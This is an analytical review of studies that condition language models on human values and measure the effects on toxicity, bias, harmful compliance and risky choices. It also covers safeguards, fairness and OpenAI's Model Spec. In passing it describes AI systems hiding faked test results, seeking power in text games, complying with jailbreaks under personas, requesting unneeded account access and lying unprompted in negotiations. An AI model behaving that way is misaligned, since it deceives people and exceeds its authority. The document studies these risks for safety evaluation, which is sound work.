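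Readers may find the differences hard to notice. When the model was prompted with two values, people rated those values only 0.19 points more prominent in its answers than in ordinary answers, on a six-point scale.

Self-enhancement was the hardest group of values to match. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's usual cautious, considerate manner gets in the way. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o when it was given no value profile. When the model reasoned before giving advice, it often considered power, achievement and stimulation but left them out of its final answer. It was more likely to keep security and universalism.

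This complicates any safety test, because power is the value with the best-established link to human aggression. If a model conditioned on power behaves harmlessly, it may not have taken on the value.

### Toxic output from 154 versions of Llama-2

Choi and colleagues started from Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, and used 154 value profiles. Fourteen of these were extreme. Ten had the top rating of 6 for one value and a 1 for every other value, and four had a 6 for every value in one group and a 1 for the rest. The other 140 profiles came from respondents to the European Social Survey, the ten who most resembled each extreme profile.

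The extreme profiles are unlike any real person's. Someone who rates power at 6 and everything else at 1 has an average of 1.5, so the centred scores are 4.5 for power and −0.5 for all the others. Achievement, which is next to power on the value circle, matters no more to this person than benevolence. The survey profiles are more realistic but overrepresent people with lopsided priorities.

A 40-item values questionnaire showed how well the training had worked. The average squared error was .076 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .108 for models that had the profile in the prompt. If this scale simply compresses the ratings from 1 to 6, the typical error after training was

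5 × √.0759 ≈ 1.4 points

Training therefore beat prompting, but many models still had profiles some way from their targets.

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model 3,000 sentence openings that invite offensive continuations and had it complete each one ten times. They counted how many openings led to at least one toxic completion. To measure bias, they had each model complete sentences about people from disadvantaged or controversial groups. They calculated the share of completions that were negative and the share of groups that the model described more negatively than its own average.

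| Model | Openings with a toxic completion | Negative completions about people | Groups described more negatively than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 17.0% | 7.6% | 94.4% |
| Tuned on instructions (Alpaca data) | 4.9% | 15.9% | 95.0% |
| Tuned on instructions (Dolly data) | 5.9% | 15.5% | 93.8% |
| Tuned on grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% | 93.0% |
| Tuned on dialogue summaries | 17.6% | 22.4% | 94.3% |
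| Value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% | 96.8% |
| Tuned on value profiles (average of 154) | 30.9% | 18.5% | 95.7% |

The rise from 17.0% to 30.9% is the clearest sign of harm in the study. It refers to the worst of ten attempts, so a single completion is much less likely to be toxic. If every opening were equally risky, a toxicity rate of p per completion would give at least one toxic completion in ten with probability

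1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

That corresponds to about 1.8% per completion for the original model and 3.6% for the value-tuned ones. The risk about doubles on either measure.

It is less clear that the values caused the increase. Putting a profile in the prompt hardly changed toxicity, and tuning on dialogue summaries, which is unrelated to values, produced more negative completions than tuning on profiles did. The value-tuned models also learned from about 8,000 arguments on social issues. An automatic filter rated only five of these arguments as potentially toxic, but training on opinionated text could still teach a model to write more bluntly. A fair comparison would train a model on the same arguments without selecting them to fit a profile.

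The value-tuned models also look no more harmful than the original when users ask for harmful help directly. For three harm categories, Choi and colleagues report average scores from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it does everything asked). For each category, they used the 11 models trained on, or close to, the value most strongly linked to it, which should have been among the most harmful. These models scored lower than the original in all three categories: 4.10 against 4.31 for adult content, 3.43 against 3.51 for deception, and 3.50 against 3.94 for political campaigning. The original Llama-2 already refused so little that value training could hardly have made it less safe.

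### Where models and people agree

Choi and colleagues then looked for links between individual values and kinds of harm. They gave all 154 models 1,030 harmful requests from two safety tests, one with 11 categories and the other with 14, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They used regression to relate the importance of each value in a model's profile to the share of harmful answers in each category.

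| Value | Links in people | Links in value-tuned Llama-2 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | More aggression, more tolerance of dishonesty | More hate speech and discrimination; less violence, deception, terrorism and privacy violation | Partial |
| Achievement | No link with violence, some tolerance of dishonesty | Less hate speech and sexual content | Little |
| Hedonism | More petty offending and drinking, no separate link with violence | More sexual content, child abuse, physical harm and political campaigning | Partial |
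| Stimulation | More aggression, rule-breaking and risk-taking | More discrimination, less illegal activity | Mixed |
| Self-direction | No link with dishonesty, mixed links with risk-taking | More sexual content | No close comparison |
| Universalism | Less aggression and dishonesty, more political activism | More deception and political campaigning | Reversed for deception |
| Conformity | Less of all four kinds of unsafe behaviour, less activism | More political campaigning | Reversed |
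| Security | Less of all four kinds of unsafe behaviour | Less improper financial advice | Good |

The researchers do not single out any link for benevolence or tradition, although both go with less harmful conduct in people.

Only about six of the model links have a close human counterpart. Two run in the same direction in models and humans: power with hate speech, and security with financial wrongdoing. Four run in opposite directions: power with violence, power with deception, universalism with deception, and stimulation with illegal activity. Two matches out of six is no better than chance, though others might pair the categories differently.

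Part of the mismatch may arise because the two kinds of study measure different things. Psychologists measure whether people hit or cheat others, while the safety tests measure whether a model gives users what they want. A "deception" score therefore shows how readily a model helps with fraud, not how often it lies. Being willing to help is usually kind, so a model trained to care about everyone might also be more helpful to fraudsters. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar for universalism, that the models followed harmful instructions in the belief that this served a greater good, but they say the link needs further study.

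### Explanations that came after the results

Choi and colleagues claim that established psychology supports the links they found. But they mostly explain each result after reporting it, and their explanations can account for opposite results. The claim would be strong if they had used human studies to predict the direction of each link before testing the models.

Power is the clearest case. The paper explains its link with hate speech by the wish to dominate others, which fits the human evidence. It explains power's negative link with violence by the training text, in which people who argue from power often say that violence must be prevented. Similarly, it attributes stimulation's link with more discrimination to the appetite for excitement, but its link with less illegal activity to a debate in the training data about police entrapment, in which both sides were strict about criminals.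 These accounts of the training text may well be right, but if a few debates can reverse a link, the results reflect those debates as much as the values.

Some of the psychological support is also weaker than it looks:

- For achievement and sexual content, they cite research in which students with lower academic achievement became sexually active earlier. Good grades are not the same as valuing success.
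- For hedonism and physical harm, they cite the study of Bahamian children by Cole and colleagues, which reported no difference in hedonism between low-risk and high-risk children.
- For achievement and hate speech, they cite a negative link with violence in the Duisburg data, where the correlation was −.01.
- For conformity and political campaigning, they acknowledge that conforming people are less politically active, then propose that such people may attack outsiders to strengthen their own group.

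Chance is another possible explanation. Ten values and 25 harm categories give 250 coefficients, and at the usual 5% threshold one would expect

250 × .05 = 12.5

significant results even if no value had any effect. Choi and colleagues describe no correction for this. They discuss about 20 links, so chance could account for a sizeable share of them unless most are well beyond the threshold. With 154 models, even a correlation of about .16 is significant.

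The 154 models are not independent either. They all started from the same Llama-2 model, learned from the same arguments and answered the same requests. If some arguments about power happen to condemn violence, every model trained to value power may learn from them. The link between power and violence will then look highly reliable across the models, although a different set of arguments might have reversed it.

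### Telling a model to disregard a value

If universalism makes a model more willing to help with deception, telling the model to ignore universalism should make it less willing. Choi and colleagues tested this in the three categories with the strongest positive links, which were deception and political campaigning (both linked to universalism) and adult content (linked to self-direction). They added a sentence asking the model to disregard the value in this context, a standard request to be helpful, honest and safe, or both. Scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 5, where lower is safer.

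| Added instruction | Deception: value-tuned | Deception: original | Adult content: value-tuned | Adult content: original | Political campaigning: value-tuned | Political campaigning: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 3.51 | 4.10 | 4.31 | 3.50 | 3.94 |
| Be safe | 2.91 | 3.34 | 2.87 | 3.95 | 2.87 | 3.51 |
| Disregard the value | 2.69 | 3.39 | 2.45 | 3.96 | 2.65 | 3.55 |
| Both | 2.54 | 3.09 | 2.43 | 3.81 | 2.30 | 3.33 |

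Asking the value-tuned models to disregard universalism lowered their deception score from 3.43 to 2.69, and the share of answers with the worst possible score fell from 41% to 25%. Choi and colleagues take this as support for the link between universalism and deception.

Asking the models to disregard an unrelated value might have had the same effect, because any added sentence about setting a value aside could lead a model to treat the request as delicate. The original Llama-2 also became slightly safer, although nobody had trained it to value universalism. So did three newer models, whose deception scores fell by 0.27 to 0.45 points. Choi and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by asking the universalism models to disregard tradition and checking whether the score fell by less.

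The table contains weak evidence that the value matters. In the value-tuned models, the sentence about the value lowered harm by 0.22 to 0.42 points more than the safety request did, while in the original model the two lowered harm by about the same amount. But the value-tuned models had just been trained on text about values, so a sentence naming any value might affect them more.

In the three newer models (Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-2.5 7B), the plain safety request worked better in seven of nine comparisons. For Llama-3.1, disregarding universalism lowered the average deception score but barely changed the share of worst answers, which was 47% instead of 46%.

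### Training on survey answers

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* used much simpler training material. The researchers wrote 594 statements that express Schwartz's ten values and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate them from 1 to 6. For each target value, they set the training ratings to 1 and kept the model's usual ratings for the other nine values. On new statements, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

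They then tested whether the change carried over to moral judgments. The models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post had a main value and a verdict expected from someone who cared little about that value. In one post, the writer refuses to lend a friend money for fear of falling back into debt. Someone who cares little about security should be more likely to blame the writer.

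In the table, a positive number means the model's probabilities moved toward the expected verdict. A shift toward the remaining verdict gets half credit.

| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 (not significant) | 7.4 | 5.4 (not significant) |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
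| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |

For most values, the models showed the same links to behavior as people do, which suggests that the training affected more than their questionnaire answers. The links for power appeared clearly in only one model, and those for conformity in none.

The researchers traced the failure of conformity to the wording of its statements. About three quarters of them contained words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", which describe restraint more than action. When the researchers rewrote the statements to describe actions, the average shift became positive in all three models, ranging from 2.0 to 3.6. When they rewrote the universalism statements to describe restraint, Qwen3's shift fell from 14.6 to −11.8. Training on the same value can therefore shift a model's judgments in opposite directions,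 depending on whether the sentences describe action or restraint. This makes it more plausible that quirks of the training text produced some of Choi and colleagues' links.

Raising a value had much weaker effects than lowering it. The average shift in the intended direction was between 0.6 and 3.6 for raising, compared with 5.0 to 18.3 for lowering. The models already rated most values highly, so there was little room to go up. But adapting a model to someone who prizes power usually means raising power, which is the direction with the weaker effects.

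The moral judgments don't measure harm, so the models were also tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records when a player seeks power or harms others. Evidence from people suggests that lowering the weight given to power should reduce bad conduct more than lowering the weight given to achievement. The models showed the opposite. Lowering achievement reduced the total violation score in all three models (by 5.0, 0.5 and 1.4), while lowering power reduced it in two and raised it by 3.3 in Llama-3.1.

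This is weak evidence that ambition makes models misbehave. The games reward players for reaching goals, and the models with a lowered achievement value also scored fewer points. They may have caused less harm because they played less vigorously.

### Creativity and refusals

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 15 values and tested whether the models would refuse 500 harmful instructions. They chose traits that show up in a chatbot's replies, such as empathy, creativity, honesty, deception and violence, rather than Schwartz's values, which they considered hard to express in conversation.

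Refusals became more common after training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and less common after training for deception or violence. But training for creativity lowered refusals more than either of those did. This would not have been predicted from human studies, since creativity is part of self-direction, which has no consistent link with dishonesty in people.

The comparison between creativity and violence is less surprising once one looks at the training data.

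| Trait | Training pairs | Answers expressing the trait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 30,779 | 21.9% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 9.4% |
| Violence | 637 | 3.5% |

The researchers had 48 times as many examples of creativity as of violence, and the models barely learned violence. Among models that were already instruction-trained, those trained for deception most often expressed transparency and accountability. The result therefore shows that a creative model can be less safe than one trained, without much success, to be violent, but not that it is more dangerous than a violent model.

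Training for creativity may lower refusals because a refusal is rarely creative, so a model rewarded for inventive answers learns to attempt any task. The training data could also matter. Arora and colleagues took pairs of answers that people or models had already ranked and reversed the ranking whenever the lower-ranked answer was the one that expressed the trait. They reversed about half of the creativity pairs, so some may have rewarded unsafe answers. But reversal alone can't explain the drop in refusals, because they also reversed 53% of the empathy pairs, and refusals rose after training for empathy.

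Arora and colleagues, unlike Choi and colleagues, averaged over several model families, so a quirk of one model is less likely to explain their results. But each trait still had only one set of training examples, and in this test the prompt also told the model to express the trait. Han and colleagues' results suggest that such a prompt can itself make a model more obedient.

### Care and risky choices

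Some researchers compare the values that models already have instead of changing them. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test called LitmusValues. They drew 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. More than 20 models chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and each value got a rating based on its wins, much as chess players do.

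These ratings differed sharply from the models' stated priorities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th of the 16 values when asked directly, but it came first in their choices. Across all 16 values, the rank correlation between stated and revealed priorities was −.12 for GPT-4o and −.32 for Claude. Choi and colleagues used a values questionnaire to check a model's training, and these results are a reason to be wary of that method.

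Chiu and colleagues measured the link between a value and a risky behaviour, such as deception or power-seeking, by relative risk:

relative risk = P(risky behaviour, if the value supports the action) / P(risky behaviour, if it does not)

For example, if 40% of the actions supported by care were deceptive, compared with 20% of the other actions, the relative risk would be 2. A relative risk above 1 means the behaviour is more common among actions the value supports than among other actions.

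According to *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, even care can predict risky behaviour. The design of the dilemmas may partly explain this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and also labelled both the values and the risks. In one dilemma, an AI system has faked its test results, and reporting it would halt trials that are helping dying patients, so the story makes hiding the truth both deceptive and caring. People can face the same conflict between honesty and care, as when someone who values benevolence lies to protect a friend.

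*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a larger set of these dilemmas and adds a misalignment score, the percentage of relevant dilemmas in which a model picks a risky action. But a model's value ranking and its misalignment score come from the same choices, so a correlation between them would not be independent evidence that values lead to risky behaviour. Chiu and colleagues have a better test, reporting that values also predict how models respond to HarmBench, an existing set of harmful requests written without these values in mind.

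### Larger and newer models

Choi and colleagues repeated one of their bias tests on two versions of Google's Gemma-3. In the 1-billion-parameter version, negative completions about people rose from 6.8% to 16.3% with a value profile in the prompt and to 19.6% after value training. In the 27-billion-parameter version, they rose from 16.8% to 23.8% with the prompt, but only to 18.0% after training. This may be because a larger model is better at playing the person in the prompt, including that person's supposed prejudices, but a comparison of only two sizes can do no more than suggest it.

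More capable models may also be harder to move away from their usual values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealised set of values, although their answers vary when researchers repeat a question. Prompts still have some effect, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh raised the match between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and users' profiles from .06 to .35 by naming the two most relevant values. They measured how well the answers fitted the profiles and how well reasoned the answers were, but not whether the answers were harmful.

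The studies that measured harm after value training used open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. Today's leading assistants are far more capable and probably resist harmful requests better than Llama-2 did, so a value profile could affect them less. It could also affect them more, because a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests can become less safe by a wider margin than one that already complies with most of them.

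## What the human evidence justifies when an AI is adapted to a user's values

Suppose a developer adapts an assistant to each user's answers on a values questionnaire, and a new user scores high on power. The developer might conclude from research on people that the adapted assistant needs extra checks for aggression, or that the user is risky and should get less help. The first conclusion is about a model and the second is about a person, so they depend on different premises, and the evidence supports them to very different degrees.

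### Extra checks on the model

The argument for checking the model has two premises: people who score high on a value do more of some harmful act, and a model conditioned on that value takes on the same tendency. If both are true, the developer should check the model for that kind of harm.

The first premise is reasonably well supported for a few pairs, such as power and aggression. The second is much weaker. In the Llama-2 models that Choi and colleagues trained, power was associated with less help with violence and deception, and universalism with more help with deception. A developer who relied on the human evidence would have checked the power models for deception but not the universalism models.

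But checking is justified even without the full second premise, as long as conditioning changes a model's conduct in ways the developer can't foresee. Research outside Schwartz's theory supports this weaker claim. According to *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models playing a persona at first complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one, and also refused more harmless requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that training on personality statements made models safer, although the training data contained no harmful requests. It also reports a test showing that the gain did not come from a sentence in the prompt that allowed the model to decline a statement.

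A developer has good reason to check every profile for every kind of harm. The human evidence can suggest where to look first, but the fact that a value is harmless in people doesn't justify skipping a check.

Some side effects of training a model on a value have no counterpart in the human studies. Arora and colleagues tested their value-trained models for 14 kinds of humanlike behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings. Training on any of the values made the models express more empathy and validate users more. A model that validates users more may also approve of a bad plan. Scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the change in behaviour.

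### Less help for the user

The argument for giving a user less help needs three more premises. The user must really hold the value, people who hold it must commit some harmful act more often, and the extra risk must be large enough to justify the restriction. Psychologists have tested only the second.

The main objection to the rule is that almost everyone it restricts would be harmless, like about 94% of the people flagged in the earlier example of violence. A defender could reply that some harms are serious enough to justify caution even when they are rare, which is why airports search passengers who are almost all harmless. But airports search everyone, so the comparison doesn't show when it makes sense to restrict only people with a certain profile.

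Suppose that every violent user would use an answer to hurt someone, and that refusing would prevent it. Let p be the share of violent people in a group. Refusing the whole group does more good than harm if

harm prevented per violent user / cost of refusing a harmless user > (1 − p) / p

In the earlier example, p was 5.6% among the flagged people and 1.6% among the rest. Refusing a flagged user is therefore worthwhile if the harm is more than about 17 times as bad as refusing a harmless user. For everyone else, the threshold is about 60 times. The profile changes the decision only when the harm falls between those two figures, since the assistant should refuse everyone above that range and help everyone below it. Both figures would be higher in practice, because most violent people would never use the answer, but one would still be about three and a half times the other.

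A user's request is usually far more informative than their value scores. If someone asks how to injure a former partner without leaving marks, the assistant should refuse whatever the person's values are.

Some models already seem to treat users differently based on personal information. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that had a short biography of the user, with or without a mention of a mental health condition. Adding both the biography and the condition tended to increase refusals of harmful tasks, but several models also refused more harmless ones, and the added information did not reliably protect against jailbreaks. Users who disclose a mental health condition may therefore get less help with ordinary tasks. A note that a user values power could plausibly have a similar effect, although a mental health condition is not a value.

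### Understanding, serving and adopting a value

Suppose a user who values power is preparing for a salary review. A model that understands this value can predict that the user will care about the job title as well as the money. A model that serves the value uses that prediction to help, perhaps by suggesting that the user ask for control of a budget. A model that adopts the value gives weight to power in its own choices, so it might request access to accounts it doesn't need when managing the user's calendar.

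The argument about the model mainly concerns adopting a user's values, because that is how a human tendency could become the model's own. The separate risk of serving those values is that the model helps with something harmful because the user wants it. The argument about the user requires only that the model understand the user's values, since it could give a power-minded user less help without serving or adopting those values.

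Questionnaires can't separate the three. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports that models prompted with values can give questionnaire answers in line with human data, but makes no claim about their internal states. A model may answer as an ambitious person would because it can predict those answers, as a novelist could, without having adopted ambition itself. A better test of adoption would use choices in which the user's values are irrelevant. For instance, researchers could check whether an agent adapted to a user who values power takes more permissions than an unadapted agent when doing a chore for somebody else.

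The method of conditioning probably matters too. Describing the user in a prompt is a way to have the model understand and serve that person. Instructing the model to become the person, as Choi and colleagues did for comparison, comes closer to having it adopt the person's values, and so does fine-tuning it on the person's ratings. Fine-tuning also fixes the profile at training time, as *Model vs. User* points out, although what people care about varies with the situation. These are reasons to prefer describing the user in a prompt, even though Poole and Jahanbakhsh got their closest match to users' profiles when they added fine-tuning.

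Developers can be wary of having a model adopt a goal even when the goal is good. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow instructions in a set order of priority, because otherwise it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

Serving a user's values still involves judgement. *PICACO* (2025), a method for aligning models with several values at once, notes that the ten values conflict too much for one response to express them all. If a manager who values both power and benevolence asks whether to dismiss a friend, the model has to point out the conflict or favour one value.

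### Four safeguards and their costs

A developer can put limits on harm where the user's profile can't affect them. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that remember their users, argues that these limits should lie outside anything a user can revise, because attackers can break a model's safety training with specially optimised text and fine-tuning can weaken it. One way to do this is to have a second model check requests and answers without seeing the profile.

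The profile should be kept away from the check because personal details can distort a model's judgement. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how memories of a user's feelings, identity or circumstances can make a harmful request look justified. The effect depends heavily on what the profile contains. The paper's remedy is a written reminder that safety comes before personalisation and that the model must never use memories to soften its response to a dangerous request.

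A check without any context can miss a real warning, such as an earlier message in which the user wrote about wanting to die. A reasonable compromise is to give the check the user's earlier messages but not their value scores. Fixed limits also reflect somebody's view of which harms matter, and users who disagree can't change them.

Developers could instead dampen certain values, for example by never letting power rise above the average. But most of what a user who values power asks for, such as career advice, is harmless, and dampening would make the answers fit that user less well. It also changes the rest of the profile, since lowering power by 2 points raises the centred score of every other value by 0.2. Training can also shift related qualities. In the models of Arora and colleagues, training for justice also increased expressions of fairness. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) measures such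 trade-offs. Developers would also have to know which value to dampen, and deception is linked to different values in the human and Llama-2 results.

Telling the model to disregard a value is easy and can be done for a single request. This instruction made value-tuned Llama-2 safer, but in seven of nine comparisons across three newer models, adding it to a plain safety request gave less safe answers than the safety request alone. Several of the differences were tiny. The largest was in Qwen-2.5, where the deception score rose from 3.92 to 4.32 on a scale that ends at 5. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer must first identify which value is linked to which harm.

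The remaining safeguard is to test each profile against each harm category before release. Ten values with six possible ratings each give about 60 million profiles (6¹⁰), too many to test. Even the 154 profiles and 25 categories that Choi and colleagues used make 3,850 combinations, and about 190 of these would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold. One of their two safety tests has only 30 requests per category, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±18 percentage points if about half of a model's answers are harmful. A developer would need to use more requests and retest any combination that looks bad.

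Tests should also include long conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, models with a persona refused harmful requests more often as the conversation went on, and became more like the same models without a persona. A single-question test could therefore overstate the lasting risk.

Fixed limits are the best starting point because they don't require knowing which value leads to which harm. Testing can then show whether they hold for unusual value profiles. Dampening a value or telling the model to disregard it makes sense only if tests on that model show a benefit.

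### Errors in reading values from text

An assistant that adapts to users' values without giving them a questionnaire has to infer those values from what they write. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested how well language models can do this. They collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's values, and asked 21 models to rank the three values each text expressed most clearly. They excluded one model from the main analysis because too many of its answers were unusable. The other 20 put the right value first 68% of the time and included it in their top three 89% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, put it first 86% of the time.

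About half of the errors were confusions between neighbouring values, and several ran mostly in one direction.

| Value in the text | Mistaken for | How often | Reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models also mislabelled security as power about four times as often as their general labelling patterns would predict. This error could be harmful because people who value security tend to be less aggressive, while those who value power tend to be more aggressive. For example, a man who writes that he has changed the locks and told his brother to stay away may be protecting his children, but a model could label his motive as a wish to dominate.

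Overall, the models underestimated conservation and self-transcendence, the two groups of values that generally go with less harmful conduct, so users would look slightly riskier than they are. The mistakes also vary by model. SOLAR-10.7B mislabeled hedonism as stimulation in 71% of cases, while Granite-3.3-8B mislabeled stimulation as hedonism in 66%. A user's profile could therefore change just because the company switched models.

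Values are probably harder to identify in ordinary messages than in these texts. The researchers used only texts that two other models had labelled identically, about a third of those both had labelled, and then chose the clearest examples. Even so, pairs of human annotators agreed on the main value for only 62% of the texts, so some of the models' errors reflect ambiguity in the texts themselves.

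Collecting more messages from a user would reduce random errors but not systematic ones. The models detected universalism less than half the time, so someone who often expresses it would still score too low after a thousand messages. The value expressed in a text also may not be the writer's own. For example, an employee who asks for help with a speech about the boss's promotion may care little about achievement.

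### Fairness and privacy

Groups differ in their values, so a rule based on value scores will restrict some groups more often than others. In Mannheim, for example, younger people valued stimulation and hedonism more than older people. Suppose a developer restricts the tenth of users who value stimulation most. If the younger and older groups are equally large and their average stimulation scores differ by half a standard deviation, the rule would restrict about 14% of the younger group and 6% of the older one, even if both groups caused harm equally often.

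The same problem arises between cultures. Most of the human studies compare people with others in their own country, so they don't show that a country where people value power more is more violent. A developer could compare users only with people of the same age and culture, but would then have to collect or guess that information, and guessing risks stereotyping them. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o portrayed men as valuing conformity and tradition more than women do, although the differences in human data are minimal.

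Value profiles are also sensitive because they may reveal someone's religion or politics. Being devout counts toward tradition, and in Italy universalism and security were related to how people voted. Users may not realise they have disclosed this information.

OpenAI's rules on memory would reduce some of these risks. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. As KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains, the new version requires a model to distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred. The model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, so it shouldn't conclude that someone is power-seeking from a single request for a ruthless email. When users ask how it used personal context, it should answer fully and accurately.

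Information that suits a private answer may also be out of place elsewhere. In the Spec's example, a user once mentioned her pregnancy to the model, and the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. A value profile deserves the same protection. Users should also be able to see, correct and delete their profile, since the model may have misjudged their values.

### Fixed limits in OpenAI's Model Spec

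OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to serve what people value within fixed limits. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

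The strictest limits in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are its "red-line principles", which include never letting anyone use the models to facilitate critical harms such as acts of violence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found these principles unchanged. The spec also has lower-level rules that users can explicitly override, and weaker guidelines that implicit evidence of what a user wants can also override.

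A value profile fits fairly naturally into this order. An inferred profile could change how the weaker guidelines apply, but it could not override an explicit instruction from the user, let alone a red line. The model also should not change some defaults based on a guess about what the user wants. For example, a user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. Someone who values power would therefore still get an objective answer about whether harsh management works.

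OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet the aim described in the Spec. Without testing, a developer would not know whether the limits hold for a particular profile.

### A climber and a negotiator

Suppose a user with a high stimulation score asks how to start climbing alone in the mountains. The score is a poor reason for the assistant to give less help, even though people who value stimulation tend to be more willing to take risks. The question already shows that the user wants to climb alone, so the score adds almost no information. The danger is also mainly to the climber, and withholding advice could increase it, because someone who never learns how to use a rope alone may climb without one.

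A good answer would first ask whether the user plans to climb with a rope, since some people who climb alone use one and others don't, and how much experience they have. It would then explain the dangers plainly and perhaps suggest a harder route with a partner, which might be as exciting and less likely to be fatal, but it would leave the decision to the user. This agrees with a passage of the Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, which says that the model may raise consequences the user has overlooked but must not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as a decision already made.

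The argument for checking the model does apply here, because a model that has adopted stimulation as a value might describe the thrill at length and the danger briefly. A habit of validating users would make this worse. The developer can ask the same question with and without the profile and compare the hazards mentioned in each answer. The tone may differ, but the hazards should be the same. The assistant should respond differently if the user seems to be a child or seems to want to die, but it should judge this from what the user has written, not from a stimulation score.

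Suppose a user who values power is selling a business and asks for negotiating tactics, including telling the buyer about a rival offer that doesn't exist. The assistant should decline to script that lie because it could lead the buyer to pay more. The seller's values are irrelevant, so someone who values benevolence and wants to tell the same lie to save employees' jobs should get the same answer.

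The assistant can still serve the seller's wish for power by strengthening their bargaining position. It can help the seller find a real second bidder and set a deadline. It can also help them avoid revealing the lowest price they would accept, since keeping a price secret is not lying.

Many negotiators consider bluffing normal and would object that the assistant is imposing its own morals. This objection has some merit for mild bluffs, such as claiming to be in no hurry to sell, but inventing an offer is harder to defend. The developer should draw the line based on how the lie affects the buyer.

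The Spec does not obviously settle where the line should be. As Newsroom America summarises it, the Spec's value of honesty concerns what the model itself knows and does, so it leaves open whether the model may help a user deceive someone else. The Spec's values of minimising harm and acting with care are more relevant, because they cover foreseeable consequences and the people affected. A mild bluff is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

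If the assistant negotiates with the buyer itself, the developer also needs to test whether a power profile makes it lie without being asked.
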